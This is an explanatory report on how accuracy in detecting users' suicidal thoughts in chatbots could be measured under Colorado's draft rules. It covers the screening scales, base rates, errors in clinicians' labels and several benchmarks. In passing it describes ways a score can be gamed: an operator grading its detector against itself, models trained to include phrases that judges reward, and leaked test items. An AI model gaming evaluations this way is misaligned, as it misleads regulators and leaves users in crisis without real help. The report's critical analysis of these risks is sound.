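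The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is an interview in which a clinician asks about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The clinician rates the severity of the thoughts from 0 (none) to 5 (a specific plan with the intent to carry it out). *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, a systematic review, describes a shorter screening version that many hospitals use. Patients first say whether, in the past month, they have wished they were dead and whether they have thought about killing themselves. Those who answer yes to the second question then say whether they have thought about how, whether they had some intention of acting, and whether they have worked out a plan. All patients also say whether they have ever done or prepared to do anything to end their lives.

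A positive result usually means any recent suicidal thoughts or an attempt. But one study in the review did not count passive ideation, a wish to be dead without any thought of killing oneself. The same answers from the same patients would therefore produce fewer true cases in that study than in the others. According to the review, the evidence on the scale's measurement properties is mixed.

Item 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The answers run from "not at all" to "nearly every day", and clinicians usually treat anything above "not at all" as positive. A positive answer can therefore mean a passing wish to be dead, thoughts of self-harm without any wish to die, or a serious intention.

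The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) are four yes-or-no questions, first developed for young patients. They cover wishing to be dead, feeling that one's family would be better off if one were dead, recent thoughts of killing oneself, and any past attempt. A yes to any of them is a positive result and leads to a fifth question about current thoughts of suicide.

*Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues, 2012) tested the ASQ's four questions against a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. *The PHQ-9 Item 9 Based Screening for Suicide Risk* (Na, Yaramala and colleagues, 2018) compared item 9 with an electronic version of the C-SSRS. *Suicidal Ideation Is Insensitive to Suicide Risk after Emergency Department Discharge* (Simpson, Goans and colleagues, 2021) compared the C-SSRS screening questions with deaths by suicide.

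| Instrument | People tested | Outcome | Follow-up | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ | 524 emergency patients aged 10 to 21 | Suicidal thoughts on a longer questionnaire | None | 97% | 88% |
| PHQ-9 item 9 | 841 patients in a US depression registry | Suicide risk on the electronic C-SSRS | None | 88% | 66% |
| C-SSRS screening version | More than 90,000 emergency patients in Denver | Death by suicide | 30 days | 18% | 99% |

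The 18% is based on only 11 deaths, 2 of them among patients who had screened positive, so its exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Even the upper limit is far below the other two sensitivities. Predicting a death is much harder than matching another questionnaire on the same day, so this gap doesn't make the C-SSRS a worse instrument than the ASQ. Some of the nine patients who had screened negative may have hidden their thoughts, and others may have become suicidal only after leaving. Hospital staff may also have prevented deaths among patients who screened positive, which would lower the measured sensitivity.

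The kind of patient studied also affects the results. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues followed visitors to a psychiatric emergency department for deaths by suicide over a week, a month and a year (*Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, 2022). Lindh, Waern and colleagues tested the full scale on 804 Swedish adults who had sought emergency psychiatric care after harming themselves (*Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, 2018). Hospitals need such a scale for patients like these, who differ a great deal from chatbot users. Screening questions tend to have higher sensitivity among severely ill patients, whose symptoms are easier to recognise, than among people with milder or vaguer thoughts.

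### Colorado's definition of an evidence-based method

In its August 2026 draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law defines an "Evidence-Based Method" for measuring suicidal ideation or self-harm as one "validated through empirical research, scientifically tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity, and specificity". Its examples are the C-SSRS, item 9, the ASQ and "structured frameworks like the SAFE-T protocol". SAFE-T fits this definition poorly because its accuracy depends heavily on the clinician, who follows a five-step guide to weigh risk and protective factors, ask about suicidal thoughts and then judge the level of risk.

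The wording may still change. The Department revised its draft in October and, as Crenshaw complained, will not issue final rules until shortly before they take effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General also chose to write rules for chatbots, though the chatbot act does not require any.

Two other parts of the August draft depend on the definition of "Evidence-Based Method". The first is referral accuracy, the only accuracy figure about crisis detection that every operator would have to report, which treats cases "identified under an Evidence-Based Method" as the genuine ones. The second is the operator's duty to escalate, which also covers users assessed as high-risk under such a method.

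The named instruments ask a person set questions, while a chatbot's detector must infer suicidal thoughts from whatever the person writes. All 524 patients in the ASQ study answered the same four questions, and a "no" was evidence that a patient was not having suicidal thoughts. A chatbot user who hasn't mentioned suicide has given no such answer. The ASQ's 97% sensitivity therefore describes how well patients' answers reveal their suicidal thoughts, not how well software can detect those thoughts in a conversation about homework.

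An operator could easily blur this distinction by instructing a language model to rate each message on the C-SSRS. The model would have to guess how the user would have answered the interview questions, and validation of the interview does not cover such guesses. Researchers already reuse the scale in a similar way. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the gold standard in clinical practice" and tests whether language models can assign its levels to a collection of texts. Gaur, Alambo and colleagues (2019) built that collection, in *Knowledge-Aware Assessment of Severity of Suicide Risk for Early Intervention*, by having psychiatrists label the posts of 500 Reddit users. The psychiatrists adapted categories from the scale but could not ask the users its questions. Such a test can show whether a model agrees with psychiatrists about posts, but not whether either would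 match an interview.

The draft's list of examples is not exhaustive, so an operator could instead validate its detector directly on text and argue that the detector itself is an Evidence-Based Method. That would be better evidence than a borrowed interview scale. But if the detector both triggers the referrals and decides which ones were correct, the operator's referral accuracy is automatically 100%. The definition allows this because it does not require the checking method to be independent of the detector. A final rule could add that requirement.

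Before the Department published its draft, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) argued in its *Pre-Rulemaking* comments (2026) that indirect expressions are harder to detect reliably than explicit ones, and that rules should not imply that operators can know whether a user is suicidal. FPF recommended judging operators on whether they have reasonable, documented processes for identifying possible risk and for testing those processes. A process standard is easier to enforce, but it would bring back the problem that a documented protocol can still miss most cases.

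### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

An operator could reply that the chatbot can ask users about suicidal thoughts directly. Computers already administer the C-SSRS without a clinician present, and Na and colleagues used the electronic version as their reference. A chatbot could show the official questions in their fixed wording, so that the language model doesn't rephrase or omit any.

How much this helps depends on whom the chatbot asks. Suppose it asks the ASQ questions in all 1,000,000 monthly conversations from the earlier example, where 1 in 1,000 is a true case, and the questions work as well as they did in the emergency departments. The chatbot would find 969 of the 1,000 true cases and raise about 124,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. Users would also have to answer four questions about suicide even when they wanted help with something unrelated,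 such as a recipe, and many would probably start clicking "no" without reading.

It makes more sense to ask only the users the detector has flagged. In that example, the detector flagged 950 true cases and 9,990 non-cases. If the ASQ performs equally well on this group, it will keep about 921 of the true cases and 1,239 of the non-cases. The positive predictive value rises from 8.7% to about 43%, while sensitivity falls from 95% to 92%. The 50 true cases the detector missed are still missed, because those users are never asked.

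An operator could avoid the small loss of sensitivity by giving a hotline number to everyone the detector flags and using the answers only to decide on escalation. Colorado's draft fits this arrangement well, since it ties one of its two grounds for escalation to a validated assessment of risk. But the detector would still need its own validation, and so would the assumption that people answer a chatbot as honestly as they answer a nurse. A user in the middle of a role-play might answer in character, and a teenager who knows that answering yes will alert a parent has a reason to say no. The operator would also hold explicit answers about suicide, which is a privacy risk. FPF suggests that lawmakers may need to limit how long companies can keep such data.

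### Why later attempts are a poor legal test

Researchers have tried for decades to predict who will attempt suicide, with poor results. This makes it hard to validate a model by checking which users went on to attempt suicide, though that might seem more objective than relying on judgments.

*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. It found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved in that time. Most of the studies had examined risk factors one at a time, so the paper recommended algorithms that combine many of them.

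Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 suicide prediction models in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*. Most of the models were good at ranking people by risk, but in most of them no more than 1% of the people classed as high-risk died by suicide. This proportion is low because suicide is rare, with about 15 deaths per 100,000 people in the United States each year. At that base rate, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 0.12%, meaning it would flag more than 800 people for each one it correctly identified.

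Newer methods have not solved this. In *Machine Learning Algorithms and Their Predictive Accuracy for Suicide and Self-Harm* (2025), Spittal, Guo and colleagues pooled 53 studies covering more than 35 million health records. The algorithms classed as low-risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. About 6% of those they classed as high-risk died by suicide. That share is higher than in Belsher's review, partly because many of the studies followed patients already at high risk.

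Even a direct question has limited predictive value. In *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?*, Simon, Rutter and colleagues (2013) followed about 84,000 outpatients who had filled in the PHQ-9. Within a year, about 4% of those who answered "nearly every day" to item 9 had attempted suicide, compared with 0.4% of those who answered "not at all". This tenfold difference is useful to a doctor, but about 96% of the highest group had no recorded attempt. A larger 2016 study by Simon and other colleagues found that 39% of the attempts within 30 days of the questionnaire were by people who had answered "not at all".

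Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2020) argue in *Suicide Prediction Models* that a prediction with a low positive predictive value can still be useful, because whether to act on it depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the action. This is a good argument for sending crisis referrals freely, since a hotline number barely burdens the user, but a weaker one for calling the police. It doesn't make later suicide attempts a fair measure of whether an operator complied with the law.

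Later suicide attempts are a poor test of whether an alarm was correct, partly because operators rarely learn what happens to their users. This test would also make a chatbot look less accurate when its referrals prevent attempts. If 100 flagged users include 10 who would attempt suicide without help, and the referrals prevent 5 of those attempts, the share of alarms followed by an attempt falls from 10% to 5%, because each attempt that the chatbot helped prevent counts as a false alarm. The statutes also require the chatbot to refer users who express suicidal thoughts but never act on them. Investigators can still review the conversations that preceded known deaths for expressions that the detector missed, but those deaths can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

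### How often clinicians agree about written text

That leaves clinicians' judgments of what users wrote. Researchers usually measure how far such judgments agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians read the same 1,000 conversations and each labels 100 as true cases, but only 70 conversations get that label from both. They agree on those 70 and on 870 non-cases, so their observed agreement is 94%. If each had assigned 100 positive labels at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, which researchers commonly describe as substantial agreement.

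If one clinician's labels were the reference and the other clinician were tested as the detector, the second clinician's sensitivity would be only 70%. A trained professional would therefore fall short of a legal requirement of 95% sensitivity, even though the two clinicians agreed on 94% of the conversations. When true cases are rare, percentage agreement is a poor measure of label quality for the same reason that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's performance.

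Agreement is high when clinicians can ask questions. *Emergency Room Validation of the Revised Suicide Trigger Scale (STS-3)* reports close to 90% agreement between raters on the C-SSRS, a figure it takes from other work. Clinicians have less information when they rate written text. In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (2018), Shing, Nair and colleagues had four experts rate the risk of 245 people from their Reddit posts, on a scale from none to severe. The experts reached 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. Paid online workers without clinical training reached 0.55, which suggests that operators cannot safely replace clinicians with cheaper labellers. The four psychiatrists who labelled Gaur and colleagues' collection agreed somewhat less than Shing's experts, at 0.73 for the group.

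These figures probably overstate how well clinicians would agree about chatbot conversations. Both teams studied people who had posted in forums about suicide or mental health, where the subject is usually explicit, and the raters could read several posts by each person. A chatbot user may write one ambiguous sentence in an hour of small talk. OpenAI has reported 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians who scored its models' replies in sensitive conversations, although judging a reply is a different task from judging whether the user expressed a suicidal thought.

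The categories can also be too broad for the law. One test that Xiong and colleagues use sorts crises into suicidal ideation, self-harm and four other types, including anxiety, violent thoughts and substance withdrawal. A model could score well overall by recognising those four while missing many of the users whom the statutes cover.

### How label errors limit measured accuracy

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 conversations, and users express suicidal thoughts in 100 of them. A clinician who labels the set recognises 90% of these cases and correctly rejects 98% of the rest.

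| | Clinician labels it a true case | Clinician labels it a non-case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| User does not | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector given the same conversations would flag exactly the 100 true cases. It would agree with the clinician on 90 of the 108 positive labels, so its measured sensitivity would be 83%. The clinician's 18 incorrect positive labels would count as misses by the detector, and the 10 true cases the clinician overlooked would count as false alarms. No amount of further testing with labels of this quality would show that the detector meets a 95% standard.

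The problem is much worse in a random sample of live traffic. Among 100,000 conversations with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same clinician would correctly label 90 true cases and wrongly label 1,998 non-cases as true. The perfect detector would match only 90 of these 2,088 labels, so its measured sensitivity would be 4%. If a second clinician with the same error rates reread the 2,088 conversations and made independent mistakes, 81 true cases and about 40 wrong labels would remain, raising the measured sensitivity to about 67%. Auditors who sample live conversations therefore need a second check of every positive label, even though positives are a small share of the conversations read.

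Label errors can also inflate a detector's measured sensitivity. Suppose a test set contains 100 true cases, and the clinician misses the 10 most indirect expressions but makes no other errors. If the detector misses the same 10 and catches the other 90, it scores 100%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. This is likely when a company trains its detector on labels from the same clinicians who later grade it, because the detector learns to miss the cases they miss.

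Evaluators can reduce these errors by having two clinicians label each conversation separately under written rules, with a third to settle disagreements. Colorado's August draft would help, because in it the Colorado Department of Law suggests that operators describe how they treat ambiguous and implicit indicators and how they tell real risk from figurative language. A third opinion does not make an ambiguous message clear, so evaluators should also report results for disputed cases separately. If a detector catches 69 of 70 cases on which the clinicians agreed and 15 of 30 on which they did not, its sensitivity is 99% for the clear cases and 84% for all 100. A statute that required 95% sensitivity would have to specify which figure counts.

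## Tests with scripted messages

Evaluators can send the same messages with reference labels to every system and compare the results. Some tests only have a language model label each message, which measures recognition. Others grade the reply the model would give a user, which measures both recognition and response.

### How DistressBench grades a reply

The largest recent test of replies is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 language models on 718 English conversations for the data and evaluation company Scale AI. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote all the users' messages. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. These messages stay the same whatever the model answers, and only the model's last reply counts.

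The conversations fall into 23 subcategories. Four clearly match the chatbot statutes: suicidal ideation (40 conversations), suicide planning (40), the aftermath of an attempt (38) and self-injury without suicidal intent (20). Others, such as grief, loneliness and uncontrolled anger, may include users who express no suicidal thoughts.

Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from clinicians' notes, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. Three judge models vote on whether a reply meets each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, their verdicts agreed with those of individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

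In an invented example that Rein and colleagues give, an adult says that everything feels heavy and asks "whats even the point of trying anymore". One criterion, with a weight of 12, is that the reply acknowledges the pain without treating the hopelessness as fact. Another, with a weight of 18, is that it provides the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US crisis line. The example lists only these two, so suppose the others bring the total weight to 120, the median in the benchmark. The possible scores then include:

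| Reply | Weight earned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 120 | 100% |
| Fails only to acknowledge the pain | 108 | 90% |
| Fails only to provide 988 | 102 | 85% |
| Fails both | 90 | 75% |

A reply can therefore score 85% without referring the user to a crisis line, the one step that the statutes specifically require. The second-best model's average score is about the same. To check compliance, a regulator would need the results for the referral criteria alone.

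### Results by type of criterion

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4%, and the lowest-scoring, Llama 4 Maverick, met 41.2%. Reference replies by the clinicians scored 98.7%, which shows the criteria are achievable. That score is not a fair measure of human performance, because the clinicians could see the rubric as they wrote.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model on these criteria |
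|---|---|---|
| Identifying the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Steps to calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Crisis services and other resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Stating that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Most of these models differed much more in what they did to help than in whether they gave harmful replies, so a test for harmful replies alone would have found little difference between them.

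Longer replies tend to score higher because they have room to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 across all the models, and a statistical adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment is probably too harsh, since including a crisis line or a safety plan makes a reply longer.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it fully

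The results most relevant to the statutes come from the 713 conversations whose rubrics cover both recognising a crisis and providing resources. Each of the 25 models went through these conversations three times, giving 53,475 results. The model met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 results (68%), but in 12,824 of those (35.3%) it missed at least one resource that the clinicians had specified. The models therefore met all the recognition and resource criteria in only about 44% of results. Even Muse Spark 1.2 missed a resource in 15.9% of the conversations where it fully recognised the crisis.

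Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the 12,824 conversations and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service at some point, while 5.5% offered no route to human help. The 35.3% is therefore not the share of users who got no referral. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice, such as suggesting a therapist when the clinician wanted a specific service.

If that sample is representative, then in about 8% of the conversations where the model recognised a crisis (23% of 35.3%), it missed a specified resource and never named a crisis service. Neither figure is a rate of statutory violations, although the 8% is closer to one. Some of the conversations it counts may contain nothing that the law covers, and it leaves out any replies that met every resource criterion without naming a crisis service, because the rubric required another kind of help.

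Grading only the last reply also makes the test stricter than the law probably is. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. The earlier referral would presumably satisfy a statute that requires one when a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

The judges infer recognition from the reply, so the identification score does not measure sensitivity. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 75.1% of identification criteria, the lowest figure for any type of criterion. Rein and colleagues say this is probably because the instructions did not specify whether a reply had to mention the danger or could show recognition by acting on it.

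To test whether the models were unable to do better, the researchers showed 22 of them their own failed replies beside the clinicians' reference replies. After excluding one model as an unreliable evaluator, they found that 85% of the lost weight was on criteria that the models could apply correctly when told about them, even though they did not prefer the reply that met the criterion. Only 4% was on criteria where the models could not tell which reply complied. An operator might therefore fix many omissions by instructing the model to include the missing step. DistressBench cannot show whether any operator has done so, because it gave every model a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.

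### Tests that only measure recognition

In *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models label 600 posts from Reddit forums about abuse, suicide and mental health. Mental health professionals had already labelled the posts for seven kinds of crisis, including self-harm and active and passive suicidal ideation. Ideation was active if the person mentioned a method, intent or preparation, and passive if the person only wished to die. The professionals also marked each crisis as ongoing or past. A post could have several labels, and 186 described no crisis.

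The table shows recall (the sensitivity for each label) for the best and worst models and for GPT-5, one of the three commercial models tested.

| Label | Cases | Best model | GPT-5 | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active suicidal ideation, ongoing | 54 | 98.1% (gpt-oss-120b) | 90.7% | 55.6% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Passive suicidal ideation, ongoing | 77 | 94.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84.4% | 55.8% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
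| Self-harm, ongoing | 74 | 97.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 93.2% | 55.4% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Self-harm, past | 30 | 76.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 70.0% | 30.0% (gpt-oss-20b) |

A model that does well on one label can do badly on another. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b found 53 of the 54 cases of ongoing active ideation but only 12 of the 30 cases of past self-harm. It is the only model that both CRADLE Bench and DistressBench tested, and it came 22nd of 25 in DistressBench.

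These figures probably understate how many crises the models noticed. If a model labels active ideation as passive, it counts as a miss, but a chatbot that made the same mistake could still send the right referral. The published results also show how often each model answered "no crisis" and how often it was right, which is enough to calculate two more useful figures:

| Model | Crisis posts labelled "no crisis" (of 414) | Non-crisis posts not labelled "no crisis" (of 186) |
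|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4 (1%) | 59 (32%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 (2%) | 28 (15%) |
| GPT-5 | 11 (3%) | 23 (12%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 (8%) | 25 (13%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 110 (27%) | 17 (9%) |

Llama-3.3-70B missed the fewest crises but raised the most false alarms, while Qwen3-8B did the reverse. The 414 crisis posts include some about sexual violence and domestic abuse, so the miss rates in the first column cover more than suicidal expressions.

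Byun and colleagues' label checks may also favour some models. A psychologist reviewed 131 test posts because GPT and Claude had labelled them differently from the human. Correcting one of these human labels could raise those models' scores but could hardly lower them. If the models had made the same mistake as the human, the psychologist would not have reviewed the post.

### Labels that come from a tested model

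The crisis tasks in TrustMH-Bench, the test by Xiong and colleagues, have a more serious problem of this kind. Their messages come from *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), which selected them from 12 public datasets. Four experts labelled 206 of them. GPT-4o-mini labelled the remaining 2,046 because it agreed with the experts more closely than two other models did.

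Xiong and colleagues then tested 12 models, including GPT-4o-mini, on sorting messages into crisis categories. GPT-4o-mini had the highest average recall, 91.7%, but much of this is probably agreement with its own earlier labels. GPT-5.1 reached 66.5%, and SoulChat2, a mental-health model, had the lowest recall, 55.2%. GPT-5.1 may have been worse at recognising crises, or it may have been right where it disagreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels. Human labels are needed to tell which.

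When a judge model graded the replies from 1 to 5, GPT-5.1 came first and GPT-4o-mini sixth. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had found a similar contrast in their test of five models, where GPT-4o-mini gave harmful replies markedly more often than the two safest models did. An operator therefore can't use a good labelling score as evidence that a model responds well.

The grades in TrustMH-Bench are also hard to match to a legal requirement. For suicidal ideation, a reply can earn a 4 by encouraging the user to seek help, while a 5 requires suicide prevention resources suited to the user's age and location. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.58 on what appear to be 96 such messages. The published average and standard deviation imply that 39 of its replies scored below 5, but they don't show how many of those lacked a crisis line.

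The models did worst at rating the severity of a person's suicide risk. On Reddit posts that psychiatrists had sorted into five levels, the best average recall was 59% and the worst was 26%, compared with 20% for random guessing. This matters for laws such as Colorado's that require escalation in severe cases, because a model that detects a risk may still underestimate its severity.

At least 11 of the 12 models gave weaker replies about self-harm than about suicidal ideation. Self-injury without suicidal intent also scored lowest of the 23 subcategories in DistressBench, at 62.8%. The statutes cover both self-harm and suicidal thoughts, so an operator that reports only a combined score could hide weaker performance on one of them.

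### Earlier tests and newer models

Researchers compared chatbots this way before these benchmarks existed. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues describe a study by McBain and colleagues that used the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, an existing test of responses to suicidal people. The chatbots' performance varied substantially, and they sometimes failed to recommend urgent help in high-risk situations.

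DistressBench covers much newer models than the other tests, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Its messages and scoring differ from those of the earlier tests, so its results can't show how much models have improved since then. None of these tests includes the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an operator using one of those models would need a new test.

### Too few true cases for a legal claim

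A test needs at least 299 independent true cases, with none missed, to show a miss rate below 1%. The table shows what a perfect score on the relevant part of each test could establish.

| Test and type of case | True cases | Highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| CRADLE Bench, ongoing active ideation | 54 | 5.4% |
| TrustMH-Bench replies, suicidal ideation | 96 | 3.1% |
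| DistressBench, the four subcategories closest to the statutes | 138 | 2.1% |
| CRADLE Bench, all suicidal ideation and self-harm | At most 250 | 1.2% |

None of these groups is large enough to show a miss rate below 1%. The 54 cases of active ideation are too few to show even 95% sensitivity. The best result on them, 53 of 54 detected, has an exact 95% confidence interval from about 90% to nearly 100%.

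DistressBench's 718 conversations would be enough if all of them were true cases under the law, but clinicians would first have to check which ones are. Running each conversation three times doesn't add new cases. A regulator could combine cases from several benchmarks, as long as clinicians relabelled them under one definition and removed duplicates.

### Comparing systems and setting a pass mark

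Scripted tests are good for comparing systems because every system faces the same messages, so no system scores higher just because it had easier users. The results are also fairly repeatable. Across the three runs of DistressBench, no model's score varied by more than 1.3 percentage points. Small differences between models still mean little, since only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically clear.

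Setting a pass mark is much harder than ranking models. Rein and colleagues regraded one run with three different judge models. The ranking barely changed, but the median score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%. If a law required 70%, the median model would pass with one set of judges and fail with the other. A regulator would therefore have to specify the judges as well as the score.

A pass mark would also need a clinical justification, and the evidence for one is weak. In DistressBench, clinicians judged that the replies they would have sent to the user met 66.5% of the criteria, and that the replies they would not have sent met 58.2%. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send.

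A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If a system repeatedly answers a clear statement of suicidal intent without a referral, the operator has a specific defect to fix, whatever the system's average score. Investigators can resend the message after the repair to check whether it worked.

### False alarms and leaked questions

Test sets full of crises cannot show how often a system would raise false alarms in ordinary use. DistressBench includes no separate set of harmless conversations, so a chatbot that added the 988 number to every reply would gain points and lose none for overreacting. CRADLE Bench includes 186 non-crisis posts, but they come from forums about subjects such as suicide, depression and abuse. GPT-5's 12% false-alarm rate on those posts is a poor guide to its rate on homework questions, which should be much easier to distinguish from crises.

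Public test items can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. A model that has seen the questions and the ideal answers may score well without handling new messages any better. To detect this, Rein and colleagues plan to release 359 of their conversations and keep the other 359 private. The two halves have a similar mix of cases, so a much higher score on the public half would suggest contamination. Judging by the published margins of error, the gap would need to be at least about two percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

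This check would not catch an operator that trained its model to satisfy the general style of the rubrics, because scores on both halves would rise. Such training may help users if the model learns to give better replies, but it would be less useful if the model only learned to include phrases that the judges reward. Testing the model with new messages and different judges would help show which it had learned.

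### Testing through a developer interface

Researchers usually send scripted messages through a developer interface, which may bypass the finished app's classifier and crisis banner. The interface can also have filters that the app lacks.

In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%). This happened in 34% of attempts at conversations in the "escalation pattern" subcategory, but in only 1 of 120 attempts at conversations about suicidal ideation. Rein and colleagues attribute the empty replies to a filter but could not determine whether it belonged to the model's provider or to the service through which they reached the model. They note that people using the consumer app may not encounter the filter.

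Such filters can also distort comparisons. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 (71.6% compared with 69.4%), mainly because it returned fewer blanks. On the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower (72.6% compared with 74.9%).

How testers count blanks can also change the reported detection rate. In CRADLE Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's content filter blocked 14 of the 600 posts, and the main results leave these out. Counting them as errors lowers the model's overall recall from 88.4% to 85.7%. For a legal test, a blocked message from a person in crisis should count as a failure unless another part of the product provides the referral. To check for a referral, testers would have to enter the messages in the app itself, using test accounts, and record everything the user would see, including any banner.

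## Simulated conversations and red teaming

To test how a chatbot handles a user who reveals a risk gradually and reacts to each answer, evaluators have a second language model play the user, and a judge model usually scores the conversation. A scripted test can't show this because it sends the same messages whatever the chatbot replies. In some simulated conversations, the user behaves like an ordinary person seeking support. In others, known as red teaming, the tester tries to make the chatbot fail.

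### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed mainly at the US mental health company Spring Health. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 100 user profiles. Clinicians chose to give 30 of them a high suicide risk, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. Each profile also sets the user's age, gender, history of suicidal thoughts, recent troubles and willingness to disclose.

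A language model then plays each person in conversation with the chatbot. In early versions it wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers told it to match the person's style and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. They recommend two conversations per profile, each with at most 30 turns. Every conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones.

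The judge model reads the finished conversation and works through a decision tree of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover five subjects: whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI system. For each subject, the judge checks for failures from most to least serious and stops at the first one it finds, which determines the rating. The chatbot gets "Best Practice" only if the judge finds no failure. If the user shows no sign of risk, the judge marks the subjects as not relevant.

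Having the judge stop at the first failure makes ratings more consistent but hides later failures. In one set of 90 conversations, the judge gave 11 (12%) the worst rating for guidance to human help because the chatbot hadn't named a valid round-the-clock crisis service. Others got that rating for a different failure, and some of those may also have lacked a crisis service. A regulator checking for crisis referrals would need the judge to look for a valid crisis service in every conversation, which Belli and colleagues say is possible.

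They also warn against using the detection rating alone to measure accuracy. One reason for caution is the small number of conversations. If a chatbot detected the risk in all 180 conversations with at-risk users, its miss rate could still be about 1.7%, or 3.3% if the two conversations for each profile always had the same result. The 20 conversations with users at no risk are too few to measure false alarms, since a chatbot that raised none could still have a false-alarm rate of 14%.

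Sensitivity is also hard to interpret because the chatbot influences how many users disclose suicidal thoughts. Suppose 100 simulated users are reluctant to disclose them. One chatbot asks sensitive questions, 80 users disclose, and it misses 4. Another changes the subject, only 40 disclose, and it misses 2. Both have a sensitivity of 95% for expressed thoughts, although the first identified twice as many people. Evaluators should therefore report how many users disclosed as well as how many the chatbot detected.

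### How well clinicians agreed with the judges

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) validated an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten user profiles. Three language models played the users, and each held one conversation per profile with each of three chatbots, making 90 conversations. Six clinicians from Spring Health rated the conversations, with three assigned to each.

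Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, and all three gave the same rating in about 75% of cases. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", partly because a different answer to one question in the decision tree can change the rating from best to worst.

Four judge models then rated the same conversations. Their agreement with the clinicians' majority view ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, and each judge was very consistent when it rated the conversations five times. The judges were less reliable at finding the worst failures, catching between 77% and 85% of the ratings where the clinicians' majority saw a high potential for harm.

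The clinicians found the simulated users only moderately realistic. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median score was 4 for how they presented as people with mental health concerns and 3 for how they communicated. Some clinicians said that the users repeated themselves, and the developers have since tried to fix this.

The simulated users also often failed to follow their instructions. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and in most of the mismatches the user seemed less at risk than intended. Ratings of willingness to disclose matched only 36.5% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common levels. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a profile marked "low disclosure" produces a hard case, and clinicians need to label the actual conversation.

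### K-Bench

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covers more risks and many more models. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which differed in the model's instructions and in how much reasoning it did before replying. Each configuration had conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated people. Of these, 160 were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, often several at once, and 40 were not at risk.

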